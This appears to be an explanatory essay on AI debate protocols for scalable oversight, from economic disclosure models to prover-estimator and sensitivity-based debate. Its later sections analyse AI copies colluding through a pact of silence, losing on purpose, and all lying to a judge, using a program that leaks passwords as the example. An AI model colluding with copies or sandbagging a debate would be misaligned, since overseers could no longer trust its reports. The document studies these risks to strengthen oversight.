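The judge's error, measured in log-odds, is the difference between the total weight of the evidence each side leaves out. Suppose a judge starts at even odds about a claim. Two pieces of evidence each support it by a factor of 4, and ten each count against it by a factor of 2. The full evidence gives odds of 16 to 1,024, so the claim is almost certainly false.

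| Pieces each debater can show | Judge's odds for the claim | Judge's belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 16 to 4 | 80% |
| 4 | 16 to 16 | 50% |
| 6 | 16 to 64 | 20% |
| 10 | 16 to 1,024 | 1.5% |

A slightly longer debate can therefore increase the judge's error before reducing it. A judge who knows there are twelve pieces of evidence can at least tell that eight are missing after each debater has taken two turns. If the debaters show their strongest evidence first, no missing piece can be stronger than the last one its side showed. This limits how far the missing evidence could move the judge, but here the limit is too loose to settle the question.

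Each side can give all of its speaking time to its best evidence, however unusual that evidence is. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, study a way to prevent this. In their model, two advocates hold separate collections of true observations. One wants the judge's estimate to be high and the other wants it low. The judge averages whatever the advocates show, without correcting for how they selected it.

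In their example, one in five observations is a 9 and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. If each advocate can fill half of the record however they like, one shows only 9s and the other only 4s, and the judge concludes 6.5. Now suppose that every observation has its own slot, which stays empty if the advocate withholds it. The first advocate can fill only a fifth of their slots with 9s, while the second can fill four-fifths of theirs with 4s. The judge's estimate c settles where the two sides pull equally hard:

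½ × ⅕ × (9 − c) = ½ × ⅘ × (c − 4),

which gives c = 5. The advocates had equal opportunities to speak, but the one with the more common evidence said four times as much.

Cao and Sun prove that when both sides draw on the same kind of evidence, giving each side half of these fixed slots leads to the right estimate if the collection of observations is large. If advocates can freely reassign empty slots, the estimate depends only on the most extreme possible observations and on how the judge divides attention. The average squared error is then at least as large as if the judge had ignored the debate and kept the best initial guess. If the two sides draw on different kinds of evidence, equal shares may be wrong, because the side whose favourable observations lie further from the truth on average needs less than half of the slots.

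AI debaters who choose what to put in each turn are like advocates who can reassign their slots. To prevent this, the designers of a debate could list tests before anyone knows the results, give each test a fixed amount of space, and leave that space blank if a debater withholds the result. Doing this for arguments would be much harder, because nobody can list them all in advance.

### Rewarding the side with more to choose from

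Heckett and Conitzer take the opposite approach. They let debaters choose freely, but design the judge's rule to measure how much choice each one has. In their scenario about the minimum wage and productivity, two opposed economists each show a politician four true examples. One economist has 32 to choose from and the other has 8, but the politician doesn't know which is which.

The politician could announce in advance that examples from countries with seven-letter names will count for more. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with productivity, but the economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that qualify. The rule has to be public, and the politician has to stick to it.

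A more systematic version is random ranking. The politician ranks every possible set of four examples at random, separately for each economist but on one combined list, and the economist who submits the higher-ranked set wins. Someone with 32 examples can form 35,960 different sets of four, while someone with 8 can form only 70. Each available set is equally likely to rank highest, so the economist with fewer examples wins with probability

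70 / (35,960 + 70) ≈ 0.2%.

If each economist showed only one example, the same method would fail 8 times in 40, or 20% of the time. Asking for four examples works much better because the number of possible sets grows quickly with their size.

Random highlighting can do even better if the economists know which examples the other has. For each economist, the politician highlights each possible set with a probability of about 0.0045. A highlighted set beats an unhighlighted one, and for every pair of highlighted sets, the politician tosses a coin in advance to decide which wins. The economist with 32 examples has about 162 highlighted sets on average, and the other has about 0.3.

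Suppose the better-supported economist has X highlighted sets and the other has Y. Any one of the X sets beats all Y of the opponent's with probability 2⁻ʸ, so the probability that none of them does is

(1 − 2⁻ʸ)ˣ.

With X = 162 and Y = 3, this is less than one in a billion. Averaging over all the possibilities, Heckett and Conitzer find that the politician can choose the right economist at least 99.99% of the time. Speaking order makes little difference, because a set that beats everything the opponent could show wins even if the opponent sees it before replying.

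In general, if the side that should win always has at least m moves and the other has at most n, random ranking has an error of at most n/(m + n). When debaters know each other's options, the best achievable error falls faster than any power of n/m. When they don't, Heckett and Conitzer construct cases where every rule has an error of at least n/(2m), so no rule can guarantee much better results than random ranking.

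When debaters don't know each other's options, extra evidence can hurt the side that should win. Suppose each debater holds one item, and the right debater's item always beats the wrong debater's, as in rock-paper-scissors. A judge who decides by the rules of that game makes no errors. If the right debater holds all three items instead, they can no longer tell from their own items what the opponent has, and may pick the wrong one. Every rule then has an error of at least one in six.

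Deciding whether the judge has a rule that never fails is NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving such problems. Calculating the error of a given rule is much easier, since the time it takes grows only polynomially with the size of the game's description. But that description can be enormous. With 200 historical periods to choose from, the politician's complete rule is a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns. In some cases, the best rule must leave part of the verdict to chance. Heckett and Conitzer give an example where such a rule has an error of 5%, while any rule that always names a definite winner has an error of at least 5.6%.

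These methods find the side with more evidence, which isn't always the side that is right. In the minimum wage example it is, because the politician is asking which kind of example is more common. But suppose the question is whether a program ever crashes, and one debater has 32 test runs without a crash while the other has one run that crashed. The crash settles the question, but if each debater showed one run, random ranking would favour the debater with 32 in about 97% of cases. Counting evidence would also reward debaters for splitting one finding into many, or for running many similar tests, which AI systems can do easily.

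## What the formal AI debate protocols pay each debater to reveal

The formal protocols for AI debate try to reduce every dispute to a piece of evidence that settles it, as a single crash settles whether a program ever crashes, however many clean runs the other side can show. The judge checks one small claim instead of weighing everything the debaters have said, and whichever debater is right about that claim wins the whole debate.

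The basic method is recursion. Suppose the first debater claims that a million-step computation produces a certain result, and describes the state of the computation halfway through. If the result is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, and the second debater says which. The first debater then describes the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, a single step remains, which the judge can check.

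The proofs in the 2018 proposal assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest second debater can always tell which half contains the mistake. Later protocols differ mainly in what they require of a second debater who can't tell.

### Recursive debate and cross-examination

In 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people playing the debaters. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates were not reliable enough. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of the argument.

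The team therefore wrote recursion into the rules:

1. Both debaters present an argument at the same time, made up of two to four short claims.
2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to its own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round.
5. When the debate reaches its maximum depth, or no challenged objections remain, the judge decides the last round. The winner of that round wins the debate.

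These rules reward a correct objection. They can also reward admitting a mistake, because a debater who challenges a correct objection may lose the whole debate over it.

The judge also has to decide what to infer when nobody objects to a claim. The instructions told judges to assume that unchallenged claims had no obvious objections, but Barnes and colleagues doubted that this was right. A debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection that has a better than 10% chance of succeeding, so what it objects to depends partly on how badly it is doing. The judge and the debaters each have to guess how the other interprets silence, as in D'Agostino and Seidmann's trial.

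Recursion also made ambiguity a bigger problem. In a version of one of the team's examples, a dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It supports this by saying there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, both statements are true, but the total counts 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, the addition is valid but the second statement is false. The dishonest debater can say "between" includes 5 when its opponent attacks the second statement, and excludes 5 when its opponent attacks the addition.

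Cross-examination is meant to stop this. A debater can question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew which claim would come under attack. Here the honest debater asks what "between" means, then attacks whichever part of the argument the answer makes false. If copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE, those a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, to NEXP, a class that is probably much larger.

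It also makes the incentives harder to analyse. A debater benefits when its answers surprise its opponent but match those of its own copies. Barnes and colleagues suspected that this game has no equilibrium, so it was unclear what training on it would produce.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that none of these changes solved what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, and they had no fix for it. A dishonest debater can often produce an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

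*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example using prime numbers. Suppose the question is whether a 600-digit number is prime, and the number is actually the product of two primes with about 300 digits each. Both debaters know from the Miller–Rabin test, which is quick to run, that the number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. The first debater still claims that the number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor.

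The honest second debater knows that one of these claims is false, but not which one. If each round halves the range, the second debater must guess correctly about 1,000 times in a row to reach the factor. After one wrong guess, the first debater is defending a true claim and wins.

Barnes also ran into this problem in practice, while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts further from one pipe than from another. The dishonest side argued that it does, using the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed. The honest side was fairly sure this was wrong, because without friction a difference would make perpetual motion possible, but couldn't find the mistake in the argument.

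An argument can avoid refutation even if it contains many mistakes. If 1,000 mistakes are spread evenly through it, each blind choice between two halves discards about half of the remaining mistakes. After ten rounds, only about one is left, and the debate may have many more rounds to go.

In these examples the second debater knows that the answer is wrong, but recursive debate rewards them only for finding where the error is. Lipman and Seppi's rule, "believe unless refuted", has the same weakness once finding evidence takes work. Here the factor would refute the answer, but neither debater has it. The judge can't reject every argument that is too complicated to check, because many true arguments are too.

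### Checking one step of a complete argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid obfuscation by making the first debater write out its entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to carry out the argument once, and the judge needs far less.

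In the simplest version, the second debater reads the steps and names one it considers false. The judge checks only that step. The first debater wins if the step is correct, and otherwise the second wins.

People don't always agree about whether a step is correct, so the main protocol uses probabilities. The first debater claims that some procedure would end in a "yes" with probability at least 2/3, and the second disputes this. At each step:

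1. The first debater states the probability of a "yes" at this step, given the results of the earlier steps it depends on.
2. Each debater supplies a random number without seeing the other's. Their sum determines the result of the step, using the stated probability, so neither debater can control it.
3. The second debater either lets the debate continue or stops it.

If the second debater stops the debate, the judge estimates the probability for that step from repeated human judgements. The first debater wins if the probability it stated was close enough to this estimate. If the second debater never stops the debate, the result of the last step decides the winner.

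Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The first debater leaves out one study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the second debater disagrees, it stops the debate there. Human raters then look at this one study instead of the whole literature. If close to 75% of them see the flaw, the first debater wins.

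The protocol rewards honesty however the opponent plays, because an honest debater on the right side wins with probability at least 3/5, no matter how much computing power its opponent has. Repeating the debate raises this probability.

The proof requires that small errors have only a limited effect on the final answer. If the probability that a person answers "yes" changes by at most δ on every question, the probability that the final answer is "yes" must change by less than Kδ, for some fixed number K. The number of human judgements needed then grows with K², but not with the length of the argument.

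The fixed number of samples can still be large. With the constants in the published proof and K = 1, the judge has to distinguish probabilities that differ by 1/600, which takes about 20 million samples. Constants like these mostly serve to simplify the proof, and a practical version could probably use far fewer samples.

A more serious limitation is that the first debater has to write everything out. If it writes a computer program, for example, it must include documentation detailed enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance. Both debaters also have to predict human judgements accurately, and the proof treats those judgements as correct.

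### How few queries the judge needs

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits a judge has to read when both debaters have unlimited computing power. Suppose a known circuit of m logic gates computes the answer. The first debater writes down the output of every gate. The second points to a gate whose stated output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location, which takes log₂ m bits, and then the gate's stated output and its two inputs. So the number of queries is at most

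log₂ m + 3.

For a circuit with a billion gates, the judge reads about 33 bits of a transcript that contains more than a billion.

The same trick works for debates that would normally give the judge a lot to check. The first debater carries out the judge's calculation, the second points to a mistake in it, and the judge checks only that point. The paper proves that any question debate can settle efficiently can be settled with a number of queries proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input.

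For an input of a million bits, the paper's estimate is about 20 queries. A question whose answer can depend on every bit needs at least that many, since log₂ 1,000,000 is about 20. Harder questions may need more. For example, the formula gives 43 if checking the debate takes a circuit of a trillion gates. The judge needs at least 17 queries even when choosing at random what to read.

The second debater supplies almost all the bits the judge reads, by telling the judge where to look. If the second debater can't find the mistake, a judge who reads 33 bits is very unlikely to find it either. Reading so few bits therefore doesn't solve the obfuscated arguments problem, and the paper leaves open what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited.

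### Estimating where a flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate is again recursive, but it no longer requires the second debater to find the flaw. The first debater, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims. The second debater, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.

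In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining subclaim is true. If the second debater gave it probability p, the first debater's reward for the round is

s × (v − p),

where v is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false, and s is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The second debater gets the negative of this, so the game is zero-sum.

To see how this deals with obfuscation, suppose the first debater divides the possible factors of the 600-digit number into ten ranges. One of its ten subclaims is false, and neither debater knows which. The second debater gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the first debater picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero, so the first debater gains nothing on average from a flaw it can't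 locate.

In the earlier rounds, the reward depends on whether the second debater's estimates are consistent. For example, the second debater might give a claim a 90% chance of being true when its estimates for the subclaims imply only 40%. The first debater then gains reward if it has already said that 90% was too high. The available reward grows each round, so catching a false estimate late in the debate makes up for any earlier losses.

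The first debater also gets a small reward at the start, based on how closely its answer agrees with the second debater's initial estimate. The second debater does best by estimating honestly, so this reward is larger for a correct answer than for a false one.

A dishonest second debater could still try to defeat a true claim by spreading small doubts across many subclaims. Suppose the claim depends on 100 subclaims, all of which are true. The second debater gives each one a 99% chance of being true but adds that exactly one is false, which implies that the main claim is certainly false. Each estimate is off by only 0.01, so the first debater gains almost nothing by challenging any one of them.

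The stability assumption rules this out. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's chance of being wrong is at most ε, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρε. In the example, errors of 0.01 are enough to overturn the conclusion with certainty, so ρ is 100.

An argument that rests on a clear majority is much more stable. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and 66 of them do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 papers support the claim, one error is enough, and ρ is 50.

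Only a truthful first debater needs stability. A dishonest one can't expect to gain by using an unstable argument, so the protocol's mistakes tend to be rejections of true claims. It may reject some true claims even when both debaters know the answer. Mathematical proofs are one likely example, because a single wrong step can ruin them, and the paper suggests checking those with proof software instead. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong. A revision in July 2026 corrected this.)

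The guarantee concerns Stackelberg equilibria, in which the first debater commits to a strategy and the second then chooses the best reply to it. If the first debater can almost always find stable arguments with subclaims it can answer, then it answers almost all questions correctly in every such equilibrium. To get close to such an equilibrium in training, the paper recommends updating the second debater several times for each update of the first.

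It is less clear whether training would find the right second debater. The proof constructs one using a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody could run it on the questions debate is meant to answer. The proof's limit on the second debater's size also grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. An honest first debater's guaranteed average reward can also be small. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, it is only 1/256, although the last round alone can give a reward of up to 1.

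### Checking subclaims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, keeps the stability requirement but gives the second debater a much simpler job. In each round, the first debater divides its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second debater then either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case the first debater loses at once, or picks a subclaim for the next round. After the last round, the judge checks the remaining subclaim, and the first debater wins if its answer to that subclaim was right.

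Suppose the first debater says that 66 of the 99 papers support its claim, when most of the 99 do not. At least 17 of the 66 must then be false examples. If the second debater picks one of the 66 at random, without reading any of the papers, its chance of hitting a false example is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%.

If the first debater says that only 50 papers support its claim, there may be just one false example among them, and a random pick would find it only 2% of the time. The rules therefore let the second debater reject such an argument. They also let it reject the false argument about the 600-digit number, since a single factor in any of the ranges would overturn it. A debater who wanted to show that a number is prime would need an argument that a single error would not overturn, such as the results of many tests, most of which a non-prime would fail.

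The protocol measures sensitivity by a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. Call a set of subclaims sensitive if reversing the first debater's answers to all of them would reverse its conclusion. The second debater gives each subclaim a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest possible total weight:

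ρ = min Σ tᵢ, where the sum of tᵢ over B is at least 1 for every sensitive set B.

This is the same ρ as in the definition of stability. With 66 of 99 papers, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, and the total is again about 3.9.

The second debater picks each subclaim with probability tᵢ/ρ. If the first debater's conclusion is false, that debater's false answers form a sensitive set, because correcting all of them would reverse the conclusion. Their weights tᵢ therefore add up to at least 1, so the second debater picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d rounds, the chance of catching a false conclusion is at least 1/ρᵈ.

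With ρ = 4 and three rounds, one debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false conclusion, so 293 debates are enough to catch it with 99% probability. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking everything would take 99³ = 970,299 judgements.

No protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. The paper proves that to be right with probability 1 − ε, the second debater and the judge together need at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ human judgements. In this example, 99% accuracy takes at least 63. This is consistent with the 20 or so queries in *Debate is efficient with your time*, because the second debater there already knows where the mistake is, while the count here includes the judgements needed to find it.

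The proof also defines the truth of the smallest subclaims as whatever the judge would say, so an honest first debater has to predict the judge's mistakes. If the judge errs unpredictably on 1% of subclaims and a single lost debate counts as being caught, an honest first debater would win all 293 debates only about 5% of the time. The judge could allow some losses, but would then need more debates to tell an honest debater from a dishonest one.

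The second debater does little more than check at random, so it may not be needed. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces debate with a single AI system that proves its answer to the judge interactively. The judge still consults human judgement on only a small part of the computation. One version of the method requires the computation to withstand errors in a small fraction of the human answers, which is a special case of the same stability condition.

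### Why a dominant strategy is a stronger guarantee

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that if the first debater can find stable arguments, honest play is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that it does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the opponent does. An honest first debater wins every time, and an honest second debater catches a false answer with very high probability if the debate is repeated often enough.

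In the October protocol, the second debater has one strategy that works against every dishonest opponent. This is more than a Stackelberg guarantee. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only that each dishonest strategy has some reply that defeats it on average, and finding that reply may require detailed knowledge of the strategy. Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the difference, since a player who sees the opponent's move first can always win, but no single move beats all the others.

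Whether honest play is dominant could make a large difference in training, where both debaters keep changing. If it is not, a second debater that has learned to defeat one form of dishonesty may fail when the first debater switches to another, and the two could keep adapting to each other without settling on a strategy. If honest play is dominant, the second debater never needs to unlearn it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes training towards this kind of equilibrium as much more stable, although it reports no experiments.

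The new guarantee also applies to each question separately. In prover-estimator debate, the first debater gets almost all questions right on average, but could still be wrong on a rare but important type of question.

Neither guarantee covers a truthful debater who has only a sensitive argument. Suppose a claim is true and 52 of the 99 papers support it, but three errors would overturn it, so ρ is about 17. If the limit is 4, a first debater who reports the true number loses immediately. A debater who reports 66 instead passes the sensitivity check, and a random pick hits one of the 14 false examples 21% of the time, so exaggerating wins 79% of single-round debates. Repeating the debate would expose most such exaggerations, but reporting the true number would still lose. The limit on sensitivity therefore has to suit the questions, or debaters may learn to defend true answers with false statements.

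### What a successful challenge leaves out

| Protocol | What the second debater can do | How the second debater wins | When honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive debate | Object to a claim | The judge upholds its objection in the last round | When the honest debater can find the flaw |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Stop the debate at one step | The first debater's probability for that step is wrong | Against any opponent, if the first debater can write out the full argument |
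| Prover-estimator debate | Estimate how likely each subclaim is | The first debater can't tell which way the estimates are wrong | On average, in a Stackelberg equilibrium, if the argument is stable |
| Fractional-block-sensitivity debate | Reject a sensitive argument or pick a subclaim | The argument is too sensitive, or the last answer is false | Against any opponent, on every question, if the argument is stable |

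Unlike most debaters in the economic models, the second debater in the later AI protocols presents almost no evidence of its own. It stops the debate, gives estimates or picks a subclaim. Under the October protocol, it could do this just as well without knowing anything about the subject.

Nearly all the information therefore has to come from the first debater's argument, and an omission matters only if it makes some part of that argument false. The caffeine review's instructions require every study that meets certain standards. If the first debater leaves one out without good reason, that step is wrong, and the second debater can win by stopping there. But suppose both debaters know that coffee companies paid for most of the studies, and the instructions don't mention funding. Neither debater gains by bringing it up, even if the review's reader would very much like to know, because this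 fact can't win the debate for either of them, unlike the prosecutor's conclusive witness in D'Agostino and Seidmann's trial.

More generally, as Holland and colleagues found in September 2026, a correct verdict leaves debaters free to choose what else the judge learns.

Designers can penalize some omissions by requiring debaters to disclose specific facts. If the first debater had to list who paid for each study, leaving out a sponsor would be an error, and the second debater could win by pointing it out. This only works for facts that someone thought to ask about before the debate began.

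## Two copies of one model as opponents

The easiest way to get two evenly matched debaters is to run one model twice. Both copies have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so they start with the same knowledge and blind spots. They may also have the same aims, even if the reward for the debate is zero-sum.

### What both copies know

Suppose two copies of a model read the same program and argue over whether it is safe to install. The copy that calls it safe doesn't mention that line 400 sends the user's passwords to an unknown server. Its opponent can quote line 400 and win. The opponent can also bring up anything relevant that the model learned in training, since both copies know it. This is close to D'Agostino and Seidmann's trial, where both sides can call the same witnesses and the second debater can expose whatever the first hides.

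Two copies with identical weights can still have different information. If only one copy runs the program in a test environment, only that copy has the results. Designers can fix this by keeping a log of searches and test results that both debaters can read.

Private reasoning is harder to share. Language models pick their words partly at random, so two copies can reason differently about the same file, and perhaps only one notices line 400. A copy that plants an error in its own argument knows where the error is, while its opponent has to look for it. Showing each debater the other's reasoning would help, but AISI points out that AI systems may be able to make credible commitments by sharing their code or reasoning, which could also help them collude.

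### Mistakes that both copies make

Neither copy can disclose a flaw that neither has noticed. Suppose each debater misses a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. Then

P(both miss) = 0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8.

If the misses are independent, ρ is 0 and both debaters miss the flaw 4% of the time. This rises to about 10% when ρ = 0.4 and to 20% when ρ = 1, where the second debater doesn't help.

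Sampling one model repeatedly is the closest thing to asking several copies. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) examines questions where a model's most common answer was wrong. On many of them, every wrong sample gave the same answer, and larger models concentrated their errors more. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) finds that new samples often reword the same misconception. All three extra samples repeated the original error in four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight, though these numbers are very small.

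In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), several people put graduate-level science questions to gpt-4.1, and in 28% of cases it gave all of them confidently wrong answers. Part of this comes from the multiple-choice format, since shuffling the options lowered the model's accuracy from 46% to 39%, and a few questions may have had the wrong answer marked as correct. More reasoning may not help. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) finds that, with the weights held fixed, reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent.

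Different models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this using answers from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

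Other researchers measured the correlation between errors directly, mostly with models acting as judges:

- Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels.
- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on three sets of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from or best explains others, with 100 human answers to each.
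- *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions.

| Study | Models compared | Correlation between errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | One small model, fine-tuned twice with different random seeds | 0.36 to 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Gemini models with each other | 0.40 |
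| Hossain and colleagues | Leading models from different companies | 0.42 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Leading models with small open-weight models | 0.07 |
| *SynthAVE* | Same family | 0.53 |
| *SynthAVE* | Different families | 0.34 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.33 to 0.39 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.74 to 0.82 |

The tasks differ, so only rows from the same study are really comparable. *SynthAVE* finds a clear benefit from mixing families, while Hossain and colleagues find none among the leading models. Their strongest three judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right on 91 to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hard questions don't seem to explain this, because adjusting for how often the small models failed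 on each pair barely changed the correlation between leading models.

In these studies, models answer or grade on their own, and nobody rewards them for attacking what another model wrote. A copy looking for flaws might catch a mistake it would have made itself, so the figures may overstate the problem for debate. They are still a reason to doubt that a second copy catches most of what the first one misses.

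The rules also affect what happens to a shared mistake. If the debaters choose their own answers, two copies that share a mistake may give the same wrong answer, leaving nothing to debate. If the designers assign the sides, one copy has to argue for the true answer but may lack the fact that would prove it. An AI judge from the same family could make this worse. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because a judge that shares a wrong answer marks it as correct.

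### When both copies gain from silence

The copies may also both know about line 400 and both prefer that the judge doesn't. This could happen if another copy of the model wrote the program and training left the model with a tendency to protect its copies' work. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) suggest in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that a preference can be shorthand for a pattern of consistent choices, so it doesn't have to be a feeling.

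Even a zero-sum debate reward may not determine what such a model does. Suppose the winner gets 0.5 and the loser gets −0.5, so winning is worth 1 more than losing. The first debater has called the program safe and will win unless the judge hears about line 400. Both copies also gain some amount if the judge never hears about it.

| Shared gain from silence | Second debater's payoff from revealing line 400 | Second debater's payoff from silence | What the second debater does |
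|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Reveals it |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Reveals it |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Stays silent |

Once the shared gain is larger than the prize, the second debater would rather lose. The first debater has no reason to speak up either, since it is winning. The argument for full disclosure required at least one debater to gain by revealing the truth, and here neither does. The same reasoning applies if both copies want the judge to install the program, since the copy that argues against installing it can lose on purpose.

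A smaller shared gain can be enough if the copies can make a pact. Over many debates, each copy is in the first debater's position about half the time and in the second's the other half. With a shared gain of 0.5, a copy's average payoff per debate is:

| This copy's policy when revealing would win | Opponent stays silent | Opponent reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Reveal | 0.75 | 0 |

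Each copy does better by revealing, whatever its opponent does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both reveal. This is a prisoner's dilemma for any shared gain between 0 and 1, so both copies benefit from a pact of silence even if the shared gain is tiny.

Zapechelnyuk (2013), in *Eliciting information from a committee*, studies experts who collude over what to disclose. Under fairly general conditions, a designer can get full disclosure if and only if the resulting outcome is Pareto undominated for the experts, as it always is in a zero-sum debate. If both copies would do better by agreeing in advance to stay silent, the designer can't count on full disclosure.

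There is some evidence that models treat similar opponents differently. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Without any information about the opponent, all but the oldest almost never cooperated. When the prompt included a score for how similar the opponent was, most never cooperated at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching completely between 60% and 80%. Three models cooperated when told only that a score existed. These results may apply to two copies of one model, which are about as similar as opponents can be, but a debater trained hard to win may behave differently from a model that reads about payoffs in a prompt.

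### Two agents that answer in turn

Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, published in November, works out what happens when agents share a slight preference about whether the judge gets the right answer. The agents have the same knowledge and the same payoffs, so they could be copies. With two agents and two possible answers, the game goes as follows:

1. The first agent gives an answer.
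2. The second agent sees it and gives its own.
3. If the answers match, the judge must accept them, and picks one of the agents at random as the winner.
4. If they differ, each agent presents one piece of evidence for its answer in each round. After the last round, the judge chooses between the two answers.

An agent gets 1 for winning, plus a small amount ε if the judge's final answer is true. If ε is negative, both agents would rather the judge were wrong.

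The judge keeps a score for each answer, starting from how likely it seemed before the debate. Each piece of evidence adds 1 to the score of a false answer and 1 + λ to the score of the true one. If λ is positive, the true answer is slightly easier to support, and it wins a long enough debate.

Suppose λ is positive and ε is −0.2.

| First agent's answer | Second agent's answer | Judge's final answer | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
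|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| True | False | True | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| False | True | True | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| False | False | False | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Sornwanee solves the game by backward induction, starting from the last choice. If the first agent has told the truth, the second gets 0.3 for agreeing and −0.2 for disagreeing, so it agrees. If the first agent has lied, the second gets 0.5 for going along with the lie and 0.8 for exposing it, so it exposes the lie. The first agent can predict this, so it expects −0.2 for lying and 0.3 for telling the truth. Both agents therefore tell the truth, even though both would prefer the judge to be wrong.

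If λ is negative, the false answer is easier to support, and it wins any debate. The second agent then gives the false answer whatever the first one said, so the first does too. This happens even if ε is positive. With ε = 0.2, each agent would get 0.7 if both told the truth, but if the first did so, the second could get 1 by lying and winning. Both therefore lie and get 0.5 each, and the judge accepts the false answer.

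Adding a third agent changes the result again. Two agents on the same side present about twice as much evidence as one, so the majority wins even if its answer is harder to support. Suppose ε is −0.1. If the first two agents disagree, the third decides the outcome and shares the win with one other agent either way. It gets 0.5 for siding with the false answer and 0.4 for siding with the true one, so it chooses the false one. The second agent so does better by contradicting a true answer than by agreeing with it. The first agent expects to lose if it tells the truth, so all three lie. If ε were slightly positive, all three would tell the truth.

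Sornwanee proves more generally that when the agents slightly prefer a wrong verdict and the true answer is easier to support, all the agents tell the truth if their number is even and lie if it is odd. When both conditions are reversed, they all tell the truth if their number is odd and lie if it is even.

These results rely on a judge who takes each piece of evidence at face value and ignores that an agent chose it, a habit Sornwanee calls selection neglect. The judge must also accept a unanimous answer, however unlikely it seems. The agents know the true answer and can always find another piece of evidence for either answer. Designers would probably not know whether λ is positive, since a positive λ is close to the disputed claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It could easily be positive for some questions and negative for others.

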